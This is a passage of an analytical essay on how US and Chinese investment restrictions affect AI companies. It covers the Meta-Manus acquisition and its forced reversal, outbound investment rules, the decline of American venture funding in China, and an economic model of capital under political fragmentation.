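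Gulf investors received very different treatment. While Chinese investors were leaving, Abu Dhabi's MGX bought into three of the leading American developers. In February 2026 the Treasury Department (2026) asked for ideas for streamlining CFIUS reviews, including through a "Known Investor Program". Faster reviews would help funds that invest repeatedly, as the Gulf funds do.

Under the bargain of May 2025, the UAE had to invest in American data centres, among other things, to get chips. Those investments therefore can't have been what persuaded it to side with Washington.

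### American money in Chinese companies

For a long time the US government had no general power to stop Americans from investing in Chinese technology. An executive order of August 2023 created one, and the Treasury's rules, which cover chips, quantum technology and AI, took effect on 2 January 2025. How the rules treat an AI investment depends on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computing power was used to train it. Investors may not finance systems for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or the very largest models. They must notify the Treasury of some less sensitive deals, and the rest are unrestricted.

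The Treasury received only about 100 notifications for all three technologies in about 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Either few Americans still wanted to invest, or they avoided deals that the rule might cover.

Congress then wrote the outbound investment programme into law through the COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Act gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue new rules, and the existing ones apply until then.

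The Treasury's proposal of 22 October 2026 goes much further than the present rules. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), it would ban covered American investment in any covered company, in practice mostly Chinese ones, that develops any AI system. The Treasury argues that no single measure can now separate advanced models from the rest, and that uses have become harder to tell apart. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model would count as a developer. The ban is not yet law, and comments close on 7 December.

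The proposal keeps an exception for publicly traded shares. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so an American fund could probably still buy their shares. Venture investors supply new money and often advice, which helped the first generation of Chinese technology companies grow, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. A fund that buys listed shares from another investor supplies neither, but still profits if the company succeeds. The US government is therefore trying to stop Americans from helping Chinese developers while letting Americans keep the kind of shared financial stake that is supposed to calm a race.

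### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research, booking and coding on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022, and the agent became famous in March 2025. That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that valued the company at $500 million, according to 鉅亨網's *大逆轉？傳騰訊傳參與135億元回購計畫 Manus擬重返中國資本懷抱*. The American rules on outbound investment had taken effect only a few months earlier.

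Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and, in July, moved its head office to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the change as a way around American limits on investing in Chinese AI. On 29 December Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion, at least four times its value in the spring.

Critics in China said that Manus had handed valuable technology to a rival. Officials reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, banned Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to reverse it. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell'acquisizione* notes that the NDRC gave no detailed reasons.

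By then Meta had paid the earlier investors, including Tencent, and had moved Manus staff into its Singapore offices. The Straits Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data* reports that from June, Manus employees could no longer use Meta's internal data systems, and Meta's staff had to stop using Manus for their own projects. On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent and that it had to delete some of the data its users had created since the sale, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*. Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September under its original founders.

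Tencent and two other early backers, ZhenFund and the Hong Kong firm HSG, had planned to buy Manus back at the price Meta paid. Benchmark did not intend to join them. In October Manus raised more than $500 million from Chinese investors, including these three. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) cites press reports of a $4 billion valuation.

Registration in Singapore did not protect the sale, because Beijing still had power over the founders when they were in China. It used that power against the owners' wishes, after the founders had agreed to sell, Chinese funds had made a large profit, and the deal was complete. A government that gave much weight to its investors' returns would have let the sale stand.

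Still, if Chinese investors bought Manus back for $2 billion and it is now worth $4 billion, Beijing's order moved a gain of about $2 billion from Meta's shareholders to those investors and the founders. Manus's annual revenue grew from about $100 million to between $400 million and $500 million while Meta owned it. Nobody could have been sure of that outcome in April, but officials may have guessed that Chinese buyers would be easy to find.

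### Beijing's limits on American money

The Manus sale also led Beijing to restrict ordinary funding rounds. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC had told several private companies to refuse American capital unless the government approved it. The Decoder's *China moves to block tech firms from taking US money* names Moonshot, the developer StepFun and ByteDance among them. According to Money.bg, ByteDance would also need approval before letting American investors buy shares from existing holders. This would restrict new American investment and make it harder for ByteDance's early American backers to sell their shares.

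Chinese start-ups used to raise dollars through an offshore parent company and then list it in New York, where their investors could sell their shares. According to MERICS, this changed in about 2020, when Beijing began to insist on Chinese ownership of strategic technology companies. That policy ruined the New York listing of Didi, a ride-hailing company, in 2021. Start-ups can still legally list in New York this way, but few do. WeRide, which makes driverless cars, raised only $120 million there in 2024, at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Manus's backers have considered moving the business into a joint venture registered in China, which would prepare it for a Hong Kong listing.

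A further set of rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026 according to China Money Network, covers investment by Chinese companies abroad. The rules let officials review overseas investments and transfers that could affect national security, and also cover services such as sending technical experts abroad or training foreigners. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thinks they are aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors who might take sensitive technology out of Beijing's reach. A start-up that tried to repeat Manus's move to Singapore would probably need permission.

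In April, Beijing told its AI companies to refuse American money, and in October, Washington proposed to forbid Americans to offer it. If the two countries were competing only for relative position, the same investment couldn't set both of them back, so at least one government has misjudged it or is worried about something else. Washington fears that investors bring money and expertise to Chinese developers, while Beijing fears that foreign owners will take away the technology and the people. Neither government considered the profits its own side would lose a good enough reason to allow the deals.

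### Why American investors had already left

According to widely repeated figures, American investors supplied over 20 per cent of the funding for Chinese start-ups in 2018 and less than 2 per cent by early 2025. The figures come from *2025年第一季度中国科技投资报告*, a report by Dealroom, a company that tracks start-up funding. The earlier figure covers 2017 and 2018, while the later one covers only the first quarter of 2025, so a few large deals could have skewed it. Both include start-ups of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with frontier AI.

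Other counts confirm the decline and show that it began long before the outbound rules. Goujon, Vest and Hanemann (2023), in *Big Strides in a Small Yard*, estimate that American venture investment in China fell 91 per cent, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, the year before the executive order. Much of the drop came in 2019. A Rhodium Group report published in 2020 put the 2019 total at less than $4 billion, although its figure for the 2018 peak was higher, at $17.4 billion.

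Poor prospects in China explain part of this. In the last quarter of 2019, venture investment in Chinese technology start-ups was 51.5 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2020). A second slump followed the 2021 boom. Chinese start-ups had raised $26 billion in 2024 by September, more than 82 per cent below the 2021 peak, and Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reports that domestic funds investing in yuan had also pulled back, a retreat that American rules can't explain.

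Americans' share of total investment fell by about nine-tenths, which a slump that hit everyone equally would not have caused, so something drove Americans away in particular. It may have been fear of future American rules, Chinese rules on ownership, or the loss of New York as a place to sell. In a survey of institutional investors, only 3 per cent named China among Asia's most attractive markets in 2024, compared with 58 per cent in 2021. S&P Global reports that they blamed tension between China and the United States, China's economy and regulation by both governments.

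The outbound rules can therefore have caused only the last part of the decline. Politics more broadly probably caused much more of it, since investors who expect a ban pull back before it takes effect.

The pattern in AI was slightly different. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) counts the venture deals in Chinese AI companies that included at least one foreign investor. The last column of the table below is the product of the two columns before it. It includes money from Chinese investors in the same deals, so it overstates the foreign contribution.

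| Period | All Chinese AI venture deals | Share with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | At most about 10 per cent | At most about $2.3 billion |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7 per cent | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1 per cent | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6 per cent | $2.0 billion |

Foreign investors seem to have been returning when Beijing acted. In less than four months of 2026, they took part in AI deals worth almost as much as those they joined in the whole of 2021. The number of such deals stayed small, at 2.9 per cent of the total, so a few large rounds must account for the increase. "Foreign" also includes investors from the Gulf and elsewhere as well as Americans. Even so, the increase is a reason not to assume that the investment tie was disappearing on its own. If it was growing again,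 that growth may have helped to provoke the restrictions.

Meanwhile, the Chinese state has become a more important investor. Tng and George find that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140, or roughly one in seven, in 2025. KrASIA reports a similar rise for Chinese start-ups in general, from less than 5 per cent of funding rounds to about 16 per cent over a decade. State stakes make Beijing less dependent on foreign money and give it a direct financial interest in Chinese developers' success. As in the earlier worked example, Beijing has more reason to race because more of the profit from a Chinese win would stay at home.

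### A model of capital in a divided world

Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation*, model what such restrictions do to investment in AI. Two economies trade "AI capital", which includes data centres and chips. Anyone who holds an amount *b* of foreign assets pays a quarterly cost of

½*κ*(*G*)*b*², where *κ*(*G*) = *κ*₀(1 + *γG*).

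*G* is the political distance between the two countries, from 0 for close allies to 1. *κ*₀ is the cost of investing in an ally, and *γ* measures how fast the cost rises with distance. The cost grows with the square of the holding, so large stakes are disproportionately expensive.

If AI improves in one country, capital invested there earns more, and foreign capital flows in. Inflows rise by up to 0.85 per cent when political distance (*G*) is low, but by only 0.51 per cent, or 40 per cent less, when *G* is 0.6. The country ends up with fewer data centres, and the shortfall lasts because each quarter's investment adds to the stock. People lose between 0.42 and 1.02 per cent of their lifetime consumption under moderate fragmentation (*G* = 0.3), and about five times as much under extreme fragmentation (*G* = 0.9).

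These numbers are only illustrative. Toledo and Montes-Rojas set *κ*₀ at 0.0102 and give *κ* as about 0.013 at a distance of 0.3, which implies that *γ* is roughly 1. With that value, their formula gives a *κ* of about 0.019 at a distance of 0.9, but they report 0.048.

When cross-border investment is restricted, economies that lag in AI lose several times as much as the leader, because they rely more on foreign capital and their companies find it harder to borrow. In one case the leader gains slightly. A leading state might therefore lose little by cutting investment ties, while a follower should want to keep them. The United States' behavior has been consistent with this, but China's has not. China may be an unusual follower with enough savings to replace foreign money, or Beijing may have accepted the loss in exchange for control.

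The model also includes "connector" countries, which stay on fairly good terms with both blocs and earn money by passing capital between them. They lose this advantage when the blocs separate almost completely. Singapore was briefly a connector for Manus, until the Chinese government blocked this route.

However, the model can show only how rivalry affects capital, which limits its use for the question of restraint. It assumes that political distance changes for outside reasons and that investment never makes the two countries friendlier or more hostile.

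### Thin ties and thick ones

Cutting an economic tie shows how much a government cares about rivalry only if the cut could seriously harm its own economy. Cutting the chip trade carried that risk because retaliation could stop car factories, but cutting venture capital ties did not. The Chinese AI deals with a foreign investor in 2025 were worth about $0.7 billion in total, compared with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States that year. A government that loses almost nothing from a ban needs hardly any hostility to impose one, so either intense or fairly mild rivalry could have produced these bans.

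Both governments have mostly left holdings of listed shares alone, though these are the larger investment tie between the two countries. American investors held about $1.1 trillion of shares in Chinese companies in 2020, and the Treasury's proposal would still let them trade listed shares. Beijing has not forced foreign shareholders out of Tencent and Alibaba. Large holdings may restrain governments, since a forced sale would hurt many savers at once, or officials may see little danger in them, because trading existing shares gives a company no new money.

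The American proposal would let banks temporarily hold shares in a Chinese company while they help it to list, which slightly favours the view that transnational capital drives the race. Listings bring in new money. Zhipu, MiniMax and two Chinese chip designers raised a combined $2.4 billion in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026. If the Treasury cared only about cutting off capital to Chinese AI, it would have no reason to allow this, so the banks' business probably influenced the proposal. But protecting the banks' fees is a much smaller concession than either government would make by slowing its AI companies down.

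A better test would be how a government treats a large stake in a leading developer held by investors from the rival country, such as the fifth of an American company that Bostrom would let China buy. The closest case is probably ByteDance, whose American investors include the trading firm Susquehanna, according to Money.bg. Their stakes did not stop Beijing from restricting new American money, and Washington's proposed ban would probably cover new American investment in ByteDance too. But Beijing's limits make those stakes harder to sell while leaving investors owning them, so this case doesn't show whether a government would destroy a valuable holding to get ahead. Screening also makes new stakes of this kind unlikely between countries that already distrust each other, so large foreign holdings in AI developers will probably grow mainly between countries that have little reason to race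 each other.
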